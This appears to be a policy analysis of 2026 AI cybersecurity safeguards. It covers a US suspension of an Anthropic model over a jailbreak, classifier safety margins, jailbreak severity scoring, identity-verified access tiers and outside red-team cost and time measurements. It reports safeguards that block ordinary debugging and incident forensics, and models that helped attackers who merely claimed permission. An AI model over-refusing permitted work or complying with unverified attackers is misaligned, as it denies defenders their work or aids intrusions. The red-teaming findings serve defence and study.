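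Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It was an "is-informed letter", which the Commerce Department uses to tell a particular company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the use of export controls on AI models and on access to them unprecedented. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that Lutnick's stated reason was officials' fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models.

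Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it could comply with the order only by shutting out Americans as well. The shutdown also cut off the defenders who were using Mythos 5 to secure software. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that it would comply, but called the order a misunderstanding. It said it had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a bypass. Anthropic argued that recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak would stop new releases across the industry. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

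The Decoder reports that more than 100 security experts and technology executives signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, arguing that the models were good at finding software flaws but not uniquely so. The government had not relied only on Amazon's word, as a US official told Axios that it had also run its own tests (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026). Commerce undersecretary Jeffrey Kessler confirmed to a House committee in July that the government had not carried out a formal review across agencies. S&P Global (2026) reports that he said the law did not require one.

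Anthropic's and the NSA's technical claims are compatible. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could write the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. This is good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers little additional help. The NSA was reportedly concerned that someone could remove the guardrails, and that risk depends on what else the technique could unlock. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos-class models, but neither side has published tests of it on a wide range of harder tasks.

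Anthropic's own account also became less favourable to the company. Its first statement mentioned only the discovery of vulnerabilities. Its 30 June statement also mentioned a working demonstration of an exploit, which is closer to what the classifiers were meant to prevent.

### The safety margin

Anthropic's main explanation for the jailbreak was that it had deliberately set the classifiers to block many harmless requests. It calls these extra blocks a safety margin. A request has to look clearly safe to pass, so a small bypass should release only material that would do little harm.

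Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100 and that real danger begins at 70. A jailbreak makes every request look 20 points safer. If the classifier blocks at 70, the jailbreak lets through dangerous requests that should have scored between 70 and 89. If it blocks at 40, the same jailbreak lets through requests that should have scored between 40 and 59, none of which are dangerous. In general, for a blocking threshold t, a danger line d and a disguise that lowers scores by s, dangerous requests get through only if

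s > d − t.

The safety margin is d − t. In this example it is 30 points, so a disguise that lowers scores by 50 points would still let dangerous requests through. The margin works only if the classifier ranks requests roughly by danger and most jailbreaks lower scores only a little. A disguise that makes an attack look like ordinary office work could cross any margin a company could accept.

Anthropic distinguishes universal jailbreaks from two less serious kinds. A minor jailbreak stays within the margin or works on some ambiguous requests, while a narrow harmful jailbreak elicits a specific dangerous behaviour. The company classified all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by the end of June as minor.

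The margin for Fable 5 was much wider than for any earlier Claude model. This made the service worse for honest users, since every undisguised request between 40 and 69 in the example goes to the weaker model. A wide margin also produces more jailbreaks that hardly matter. If a company blocks ordinary debugging, anyone who gets the model to debug anyway has bypassed a safeguard, and a report of the bypass can sound alarming to someone who doesn't know where the danger line is. Anthropic chose the margin to make failures less harmful, but it had no agreed way to show outsiders that a particular failure fell within it.

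### The return and a narrower biology block

The government restored access in stages. In a letter of 26 June, reported in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick cited "significant progress" and allowed organisations on an approved list to use Mythos 5. Four days later the Commerce Department withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. In his announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick referred to a new evaluation of the risk of diversion.

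By then Anthropic had trained a classifier to block the technique described in Amazon's report. It does so in more than 99% of cases, and Anthropic says the responses that still get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. The company had also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. The government has not said how much each of these influenced its decision, so the decision doesn't show that it agreed with Anthropic about the original jailbreak.

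The repair makes the administration's request look more reasonable than Anthropic's first statement suggested. Sacks had asked for a fix to one jailbreak, and Anthropic produced it in under three weeks. But that was far longer than the 90 minutes the Anthropic source described, and the 99% figure applies to one technique, so it doesn't measure how well the safeguards stop others. Anthropic reports that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, examined both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes an outside test in which the safeguards also held.

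The new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic gave no figure for the increase. It therefore disrupts a very common use of the model to prevent an output that Anthropic considered nearly harmless. Classifiers also interrupted security research. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes using Fable 5 to look for academic work on jailbreaks, triggering a classifier and ending up with Opus 4.8.

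On 7 August Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards with a rewritten classifier, which reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic said that users would get Fable 5's help more often with lab results, symptoms and biology lessons, and that doctors and nurses could use it for more clinical work. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design were still sent to a fallback model, by then the newer Claude Opus 5, so professional biologists and drug developers still couldn't rely on Fable 5.

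Anthropic cites the blood-pressure drug captopril to explain why it held back there. Scientists developed the drug by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A request to isolate such a toxin gives a classifier little evidence of whether the user wants a medicine or a poison. Better training data can help a classifier distinguish a patient's question from a laboratory protocol, but it can't show why someone wants a protocol that has both uses. Anthropic plans to give vetted researchers separate access for those cases.

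The design still includes fallback to a less capable model. Anthropic says on a current help page that Fable 5 and its successors, Fable 5.1 and 5.2, run classifiers on every user request. Most blocked requests may get an answer from the less capable model, but some, such as attempts to extract the model's reasoning, get no answer.

### Four categories of cyber use

After Claude Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a description of what the cybersecurity classifiers should and shouldn't block. It sorts requests by how useful they are to attackers compared with defenders.

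| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, moving stolen data out of a network | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known, legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
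| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing malware | Allow; any block is probably a false positive |

Even the prohibited list includes things that defenders sometimes do, such as evading detection software to test it. Anthropic blocks them because they help attackers far more than defenders. The high-risk activities are part of a security tester's normal work, but they are legitimate only if the tester is authorised, which the text of a request can't prove. These classifiers don't cover fraud, cheating in games or getting around website captchas.

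Vulnerability discovery appears twice in the table because Anthropic wants to block Fable 5 from finding flaws that only it can find, but allow it to find the rest so that defenders can repair them. This aim is sensible but hard for a classifier to apply, because when a user asks for a code review, nobody yet knows whether the code contains a simple mistake or a flaw that only the best model would notice. The output classifier has more to go on once the answer begins, but it would still have to estimate what competing models could have found. The safety margin covers some of this uncertainty by blocking requests that would probably have led only to simple flaws.

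These categories also weaken Anthropic's description of Amazon's finding as a borderline case involving routine defensive work. Finding vulnerabilities fits that description, since weaker models could find the same ones. But Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk and says that it blocks the automatic generation of exploits, and Fable 5 had written code to demonstrate one. The demonstration may have given attackers nothing new and still have been output that the classifiers should have stopped. Anthropic's severity scale measures only harm, not whether a safeguard did its assigned task.

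### Scoring a jailbreak

Anthropic modelled its draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. The five levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it.

An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes. Capability gain measures how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, with a top score of 4 for output that matches a domain expert's or greatly speeds up such experts. Many errors that only an expert could spot lower the score. Breadth measures how many kinds of task or target the same technique works on, with a score of 0 if it works on only a single vulnerability. Ease of weaponization measures how much effort and skill with AI models an attacker who knows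 the technique needs to turn it into a working attack. Discoverability measures how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets the top score, and one that took months of specialist work or that a trusted reporter keeps secret gets 0.

The assessor adds the four scores and reads the level from the total. Adding them makes sense if each point stands for a multiplication of the risk. If one extra point multiplies risk by k, then

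risk ∝ k^(G + B + W + D),

where G, B, W and D are the scores for capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponization and discoverability. With k = 3, for instance, a jailbreak whose total is two points higher is nine times as serious. Anthropic doesn't specify a value for k and describes the scale as logarithmic only "in spirit".

If a jailbreak's capability gain is zero, Anthropic stops the scoring and assigns CJS-0. Such a jailbreak gives attackers nothing new, so it creates no extra risk however easy it is to find, but its other scores would still add up to a positive total.

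Adding the scores can also give jailbreaks of very different severity the same total. One that scores 4 for capability gain and 0 on everything else gets the same total as one that scores 1 on every axis, though the first might let the model find a devastating flaw and the second might be a minor nuisance. To handle such cases, Anthropic treats the calculated level as a minimum, which an assessor may raise but not lower. An assessor might raise it if, for example, the model has found a new critical flaw in widely used software or no quick repair exists.

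Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in Log4j, which is logging software built into a vast number of other programs. The flaw became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model finding it at that time, assuming no other tool could. The capability gain is large, and the flaw's wide reach would give an assessor reason to raise the level even if the technique worked on nothing else. If a present-day model finds the same flaw after the same kind of jailbreak, the capability gain is zero, because every vulnerability scanner detects it. The scoring then stops at CJS-0, even though the model's output is the same.

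This rule would also give Amazon's report a CJS-0 if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right. The rule wouldn't have settled the dispute in June, though. Officials believed that the jailbreak unlocked dangerous capabilities, so they would have disagreed with Anthropic about the first score, which decides whether the other three count.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed its own system for rating jailbreaks. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026), it is also modelled on CVSS and grades jailbreaks by capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. These correspond closely to Anthropic's first three axes. The larger change is the backing of Meta and of OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival. Anthropic had named Amazon, Microsoft and Google as drafting partners for its system,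 but not those two companies.

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes scoring jailbreaks on universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion, a different set of axes from Anthropic's. Universality resembles breadth, unlocks covers how dangerous the released content is, and diffusion covers how many people could obtain or reproduce the technique. Depth, which has no direct equivalent among Anthropic's axes, measures whether a jailbreak works for one exchange, a long conversation or an extended task that an agent carries out alone. This matters for a model like Fable 5 because an attacker who can direct an agent through a whole intrusion can do much more than one who gets a single useful answer.

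### A baseline that moves

Capability gain depends on what other models can do, so the severity of a given output falls as they improve. Anthropic has a good reason to measure severity this way: if an attacker can get the same vulnerability from Haiku 4.5, blocking Fable 5 barely slows the attack, but it does stop a defender from using Fable 5 to find and repair the flaw. A developer can use a score based on capability gain to estimate how much protection an urgent patch would provide.

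The score doesn't measure how dangerous the world has become. A vulnerability that every model can find may do more damage than one that only a single model can find, even though any jailbreak used to find it scores zero. An agency that followed only these scores would see individual incidents rated as less serious while the overall threat grew. It would need a separate measure of what attackers can do with all available models together.

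The baseline also depends on the least careful company. If one company releases a powerful model with weak safeguards, its abilities become widely available, and a competitor can then rate leaks of the same abilities from its own model as harmless. The same problem arises if two companies release models with a new hacking ability in the same month, and both models have a jailbreak that exposes it. If each company counts the other's jailbroken model as an available tool, both jailbreaks score zero, even though attackers have gained an ability that nobody had a month before. A stricter baseline would count only what other models do without a bypass. Anthropic made that comparison in its June statement, which said that other public models could find the vulnerabilities without a bypass.

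The result of a comparison between models can depend on how the test is set up. A weaker model may match a stronger one at recognising a flaw when shown the right file, but fail to find the flaw in a large program. Anthropic's announcement gives the results of its comparison but not the set-up, so outsiders can't tell which kind of test the weaker models passed.

Scores can also become too low when a developer releases a more capable model, because an old technique that still works on it may expose much more than before. An assessor would have to rescore the technique for each new model, as well as whenever competing models improve.

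### Developers as their own assessors

A company that rates jailbreaks of its own product has an interest in low scores. In June, a low rating would have supported Anthropic's case for putting Fable 5 back on sale. Resilient Cyber compares this to software vendors that score their own vulnerabilities, and expects the same doubts about credibility. Its author would prefer an independent body such as OWASP, a security organisation that is developing a scoring system for AI. The author is a founding member of that project and so also has an interest in who does the scoring.

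In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave draws on experience at FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many leading developers. Gleave says the developers listen to jailbreak reports but dispute the severity of findings, decide alone how quickly to update their safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act.

Anthropic's rule against lowering a calculated level offers some protection, but it applies only after someone has chosen the four scores. A developer that wants a low result can score capability gain as zero, which ends the process. Outsiders can provide a stronger safeguard by checking part of the work. Anyone with access to the comparison models can test whether those models find the same vulnerability, and Anthropic has promised to share serious jailbreaks and the repairs with government testers. It has also opened a programme for security researchers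 to submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. But the developer still has the best access to the model without its safeguards, and so to evidence of what a jailbreak might release beyond the reported examples.

CNAS would give the job to the government. CAISI and the NSA would receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak, test it on models from different companies and match the response to the severity, from a simple patch to withdrawal from public use. This would remove the commercial conflict of interest and let people with access to several models compare them. The government would still need to publish its reasons. The NSA had already given its view before the June order, yet the letter Anthropic received didn't explain the specific concern, so neither the company nor outside experts could test the government's assessment.

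The score covers the technique and the model but not the system around them, regardless of who assigns it. Resilient Cyber points out that jailbreaking a customer-service chatbot is very different from jailbreaking an agent that controls a company's servers, even if the technique is identical. Security teams had the same trouble with CVSS, which rates a flaw without considering whether attackers are using it or whether the affected machine is exposed to the internet. The US government eventually stopped basing its repair deadlines on CVSS scores alone and adopted a method that considers such circumstances. A company that runs Fable 5 as an agent would likewise have to combine Anthropic's rating with its own list of what the agent can read, change and send.

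## Identity checks and tiered access for security professionals

A company pays a penetration tester to break into its own systems, and the tester may type exactly the same request as a criminal planning an attack. A classifier that reads only the text has to give both requests the same score. The requests differ only in who is asking and whether the owner of the target has agreed, so Anthropic and OpenAI check who their customers are before unlocking such work.

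Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 1,000 people send the same security request, and 50 are attackers while the rest are security professionals. Blocking the request turns away 950 professionals, and allowing it helps 50 attackers. If an identity check admits 90% of the professionals and 4% of the attackers, 855 professionals and two attackers get an answer. Attackers then make up about 0.2% of the people served instead of 5%, but the check still wrongly turns away 95 professionals.

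### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated on 6 October 2026, describes the company's version of this check. Customers who pass it get weaker cybersecurity safeguards on recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. The programme now has three tiers. Until October it had only one, which did not cover Mythos.

| Tier | Work it unlocks | Who may apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
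|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming suspected flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations, reviewed with the US government | Up to 25 | None |

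An individual applicant shows a physical identity document and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, a testing firm needs evidence in its own name, such as a professional accreditation or a recent credit for finding a security flaw. A smaller firm without such evidence can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers and supplies a recent client reference or redacted report. Anthropic prefers evidence it can look up in a public registry, and says a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

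Anthropic relies on in-house and government red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and it doesn't describe checking the individual approvals. The programme therefore verifies who the customer is much more firmly than it verifies that a particular test is authorised.

Anthropic can refuse access for reasons other than identity. An earlier October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* says the company considers whether someone could divert the capabilities or compel an organisation to hand over access. The company is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Because the identity check also accepts driving licences, it wouldn't by itself have solved the problem that forced the shutdown in June, when Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality.

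Members normally have to let Anthropic retain their data so that it can monitor for misuse. This gives the company a second chance to catch an attacker who has passed the identity check. Organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos models can use the programme internally without data retention, which makes such an attacker much harder to catch. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the records in cloud storage they control, which would protect confidentiality while preserving the records.

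### Restricted access to Mythos

The October change widened access to a family of models that Anthropic had restricted to a small group. In April 2026 the company started Project Glasswing, which gave organisations that secure critical software access to Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) put their number at about 40 and reported that Anthropic considered the model too dangerous to release widely. Six months later, an independent researcher with a paid account could apply to use its successors with safeguards set for Defense Access. Glasswing members moved to the Specialized tier.

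Between these steps, Anthropic tried another kind of access control, which limits what the user receives. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced in August that business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code in a product called Claude Security. They get a list of flaws with suggested patches, but they can't prompt Mythos 5, so they can't ask it for an attack. Anthropic argues that direct access carries the greatest risk. A list of flaws in someone else's code can still help an attacker, so the design also depends on customers scanning only code they own.

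### OpenAI's Trusted Access

OpenAI began with wider access. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which it describes as a framework based on identity and trust, started earlier in 2026 and gained more tiers in April. It's now part of Daybreak, a set of security products, with a Blue tier for most defenders and a Red tier for advanced testing and vulnerability research.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) measures the difference between the tiers. The company collected advanced requests, such as developing exploit chains or bypassing a login, and counted how often each model completed them. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests with its normal safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained for security work and available only with Red access, completed 95.0%.

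Blue access removed the cybersecurity checks around GPT-5.6 Sol but barely changed the result, because the model's own training still made it refuse. OpenAI had to train a different model to serve these users. The test is weak evidence of how useful Blue access is for everyday defence, because it consists of requests that Blue isn't meant to unlock. It does show that Red relies heavily on its identity check, because the model itself refuses only one in twenty advanced requests from people who pass it.

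By 30 November, OpenAI had reduced what the Blue tier allows on its newest models. Blue users get reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol but not on GPT-6.2 Astra, which needs Red approval. GPT-6 Cyber, a newer specialised model, requires a separate approval on top of Red. Reduced refusals are off by default, even for approved users, and have to be switched on for the request. This applies the principle of least privilege to users, since a tester drafting an email doesn't need a model that writes exploits.

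OpenAI's and Anthropic's checks are broadly similar. Both companies offer individuals only the lowest tier and forbid customers to pass access on to their own clients without separate approval. OpenAI publishes less about the evidence it wants, but it may ask about an applicant's organisation, security abilities and planned work. It may also verify an enterprise as a whole instead of checking each person's identity. At Anthropic too, an administrator can add users after approval. Both companies therefore rely on employers to vet many of the people who use these models.

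Anthropic and OpenAI set different outer limits. In every tier, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks (which overwhelm a system with traffic), physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious intent. It also keeps its biology safeguards on. OpenAI's main rule forbids compromising a system with malicious intent, without authorisation or beyond the authorisation given. A classifier can check a request for signs of extortion, but it can't verify whether a contract authorises the work. A ban on stated malicious intent also won't stop users who hide their intent.

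### Attackers who said they had permission

In August 2026, Cisco's threat-research group, Talos, published findings from prompt logs that attackers had accidentally left exposed, including logs from Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. The model had to judge whether the attackers were authorised. Most of them simply claimed to have permission or to own the target, and the model complied.

The models didn't always accept a claim of authorisation. Some requested written proof, one refused to run a dangerous test on a live website, and another objected only after it had built the basic attack tool. Talos found this inconsistency across models and platforms, but it didn't publish the share of attempts that succeeded. Its sample also consists of people careless enough to expose their own logs, and more careful attackers may behave differently. The logs are good evidence that an unsupported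 claim often works, but they can't be used to estimate the success rate reliably.

Talos also had trouble telling some of the attackers from professionals. One set of 64 sessions contained signs of genuine consultancy work, such as a report attributed to a security company, but also password attacks on a server that the user had acknowledged wasn't part of the target. If specialists can't tell from the logs, a model partway through the conversation is unlikely to. Refusing every doubtful request would also fail the professionals the model is supposed to help. Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios in *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) that models are "in a tough spot" because they have to support professional vulnerability researchers.

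When a user claims permission to test a system, any proof they give the model is just more text from the same person, and the model usually can't contact the system's owner to confirm it. The check has to happen outside the model, in software that looks up the account's approved tier in a record the user can't change by typing. Most computer systems already work this way. A bank's website, for example, grants administrator access based on the account's stored permissions rather than the user's word.

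However, tiered access moves only part of the decision out of the model. An account's approval lasts for months, but permission for a break-in test covers particular systems at particular times, so a verified tester can still point the model at a system outside the contract. OpenAI leaves this part of the check to customers, advising them to specify which systems and actions are authorised and to enforce those limits with permission profiles. CaMeL, an agent design covered later, also enforces permissions outside the model, but for an agent's actions.

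### How access controls fail

Attackers who can't get access just by claiming to be security professionals may try to enrol with a forged document or a shell company. Requiring registry entries, a year of registration and certified staff makes this slower and more expensive, but it also disadvantages honest newcomers who have no track record.

Identity checks can also fail when an account is stolen, because the person using it is no longer the one the provider checked. Talos found that some attackers appeared to be using compromised business accounts and access tokens, though it didn't say that these had special security permissions. Anthropic requires Defense Access members to use multi-factor authentication and to replace API keys (the codes that let software use an account) at least every seven days. A key stolen at a random point in a seven-day cycle would work for three and a half days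 on average. From 15 December, Anthropic will ban long-lived keys in this tier and require phishing-resistant authentication. OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since September.

Good authentication doesn't help if an approved user shares an account or misuses it. Anthropic asks organisations in the two higher tiers to confirm that they run background checks and control staff devices. It also caps the number of users, and an organisation that exceeds its cap in the developer console loses the special access in every workspace until it is back under the cap. Defense Access is looser, because approval on a Team plan covers every user in the organisation, including people who never do security work.

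Unauthorised users can also get in through suppliers, as they did in the best-documented case involving a restricted model. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that a small group from a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. The group reportedly used the credentials of a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor. According to Fortune (2026), it also drew on leaked information about the company's past practices and still had access when Bloomberg published the story about two weeks later, in April.

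The group reportedly didn't use the model for cybersecurity, and Anthropic said it had no indication that the activity reached beyond the supplier's systems. The harm seems to have been small because of how these users chose to use the model. The restriction to about 40 organisations was based on the assumption that equally strict controls covered everyone with a technical route to the model. Anthropic's October rules address one version of this problem. A company that relies on outside testers can't extend its own approval to them, and the testing firm should apply for its own.

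### Waiting, papers and blocked work

Defenders object that these controls hinder their work while attackers ignore them. When OpenAI introduced the Blue and Red tiers, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models. In *The safety penalty*, his term for this burden, Bianco (2026) argues that it is greatest during an attack, when every refusal sends an analyst back to working by hand. His main example is Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. While it was investigating a break-in in July, its usual cloud model refused to do the forensic work, and switching to another model delayed the response.

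An access tier with a two-day target can't help a team that discovers in the middle of an incident that its model will refuse. The team has to find this out and apply beforehand. Bianco recommends that security teams measure refusals in advance and keep a fallback model ready.

The burden is different for people who do security work occasionally. techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) is an angry account by an engineer who asked Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in his own product. Claude Code found a flaw with a one-line fix, but a safeguard then stopped the work. He objected to waiting for approval, handing over an identity document and giving up any exemption from data retention, with no guarantee of being accepted. He found and fixed the problem with an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run.

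Under Anthropic's categories, repairing one's own software needs no special access, so this block looks like a false positive. Better classifiers could prevent it without an identity check. But the engineer also wanted to know whether published attack code would work against his services, which is the sort of dual-use question the Defense tier exists for. The identity check is reasonable for a full-time analyst who makes such requests every day. For an engineer with one question a month, it may be more trouble than the answer is worth, and some will not ask.

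### Open-weight models and the value of delay

The most serious objection to tiered access is that attackers can choose the same model the engineer did. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, nobody can enforce an identity check on it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a test by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, refused none of the offensive hacking tasks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued as early as June that such models had closed the capability gap with frontier models.

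Open-weight models are close to the best closed models in cybersecurity, but measurements still show a gap. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared models on a cybersecurity index from the research group Epoch AI. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model, matched the scores that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) repeated the finding in *The Epoch Brief* in October. In July, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had estimated a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

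The Talos logs are some evidence that the gap matters to attackers. Many attackers kept using closed models and arguing with the refusals, and some apparently used stolen accounts. They would have had little reason to do this if a model they could download for free worked equally well. However, Talos collected the logs from tools that mostly run closed models, so attackers who had already switched to downloadable ones would be harder to find. At least one attacker switched after a refusal and got what he wanted.

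Anthropic's case for restricting Mythos accepts that similar models will spread. Project Glasswing was meant to give defenders time to find and fix flaws before that happened. How much the time is worth depends on how quickly they fix them. If defenders repair half of the remaining flaws every h months, and attackers get an equivalent model after a gap of g months, the share of flaws still open at that point is

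share left = 2^(−g/h).

If half of the remaining flaws are repaired every three months, 25% are left after a six-month delay. If repairing half takes a year, 71% are left, so the delay achieves much less. At the faster repair rate, shortening the delay to four months leaves 40% of the flaws instead of 25%.

A published fix for a software flaw doesn't protect users until they have the update, and in the meantime it can help attackers. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks before the fixes reached users, for about $1,000 per attack.

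The delay also helps only defenders who can use the restricted model during that time. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, matched Mythos 5 on three simulated networks, though neither completed the hardest. Mythos 5 came out in June, about five months before the Kimi weights were released in November. Glasswing members could use Mythos 5 for nearly all of that time, and large customers could scan their code with it from late August. Independent researchers could not apply for direct access to a Mythos model until October, about a month before anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro.

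## Outside tests of how much effort it takes to break safeguards

An attacker who can't pass an identity check can still try to jailbreak the version of a model that is open to everyone. Testers outside the AI companies measure how much effort a jailbreak takes by the hours an expert needs, the cost in dollars, or the share of attempts that succeed. A model can look well defended on one of these measures and weak on another.

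### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes stress tests in which the Institute's experts act as attackers and look for a universal jailbreak that gets answers about as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. By December 2025, they had found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested.

In its best-known comparison, the Institute tested two leading models, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. Its expert broke the older model's safeguards in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the newer model's safeguards took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack. The two attacks got answers to 98% and 89% of the harmful requests. The Institute expects a novice would need far longer.

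Each time comes from one stress test, so the factor of 40 is imprecise. If an expert has the same small chance of success in every minute of searching, the search time depends heavily on luck. Even with two equally hard models, the second search would take at least 42 times as long as the first in one pair out of 43. The newer model was therefore probably harder to break, but a gap of this size would be unsurprising whether it was 5 times as hard or 300 times. The older model's 10 minutes also partly reflects a failure to patch a known weakness, and fixing that alone might have raised its time considerably.

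A company's safeguards can be much stronger on one subject than on another. For one model, the Institute's experts needed five hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse but only 10 minutes for a different kind of harmful request. Safeguards also differ between companies. In tests on biological misuse, breaking the safeguards took 30 minutes for one recent model and more than ten times as long for another.

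The Institute attributes these differences mainly to how much effort a company puts into its safeguards. It compared models' resistance to attacks from a public contest with their scores on a difficult science test, and the scores explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Davies draws the same conclusion in *State of Jailbreaks* and adds that attacks grow more sophisticated as defences improve.

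In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Its testers needed less than 12 hours on each service to get an attack plan that GAO judged feasible, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). Two of the plans involved a homemade bomb, and the other two involved a physical attack on the electrical grid. GAO gives only an upper limit on the time, so its result doesn't rank the services. Because the tests were covert, the companies' usual account monitoring was presumably running, but it didn't stop the testers before they got the plans.

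### Dollars for a universal jailbreak

The number of hours it takes to break a safeguard depends on which expert is trying. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a technical report from FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tried to make the comparison more uniform by running the same attacks on four companies' flagship models in July 2026. They collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from published research, code repositories and online forums. These can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways. The team tested 1,000 random combinations and another 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer.

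The test set has 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Half are technical requests that outside experts reviewed, and the other half make the harmful purpose plain. To save money, FAR.AI tried each combination on eight requests per domain, then on 24 others, and dropped it if it worked on fewer than half at either stage. It tested the remaining combinations on all 72 requests. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of them in one domain.

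| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert-chosen combinations | Average cost per random find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The average cost is FAR.AI's total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks it found. This can understate what an attacker would pay for the first one, especially if many of the finds are near-copies of each other. Timm and colleagues therefore made a stricter estimate for each domain:

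cost ≈ price per attempt × combinations tried × attempts per combination.

The number of combinations includes a correction for near-copies. On this estimate, a universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures exclude biology, where random search found no universal jailbreaks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* has the headline claim that both models broke for under $300, which is true of the averages but not of the stricter estimate for Gemini. Both methods assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools. Other assumptions about how the attacker tests combinations change the costs severalfold but don't change the ranking.

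For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI could estimate only a minimum cost, about $14,200. If a share p of all combinations were universal jailbreaks, the chance of finding none in 1,000 random draws would be

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰,

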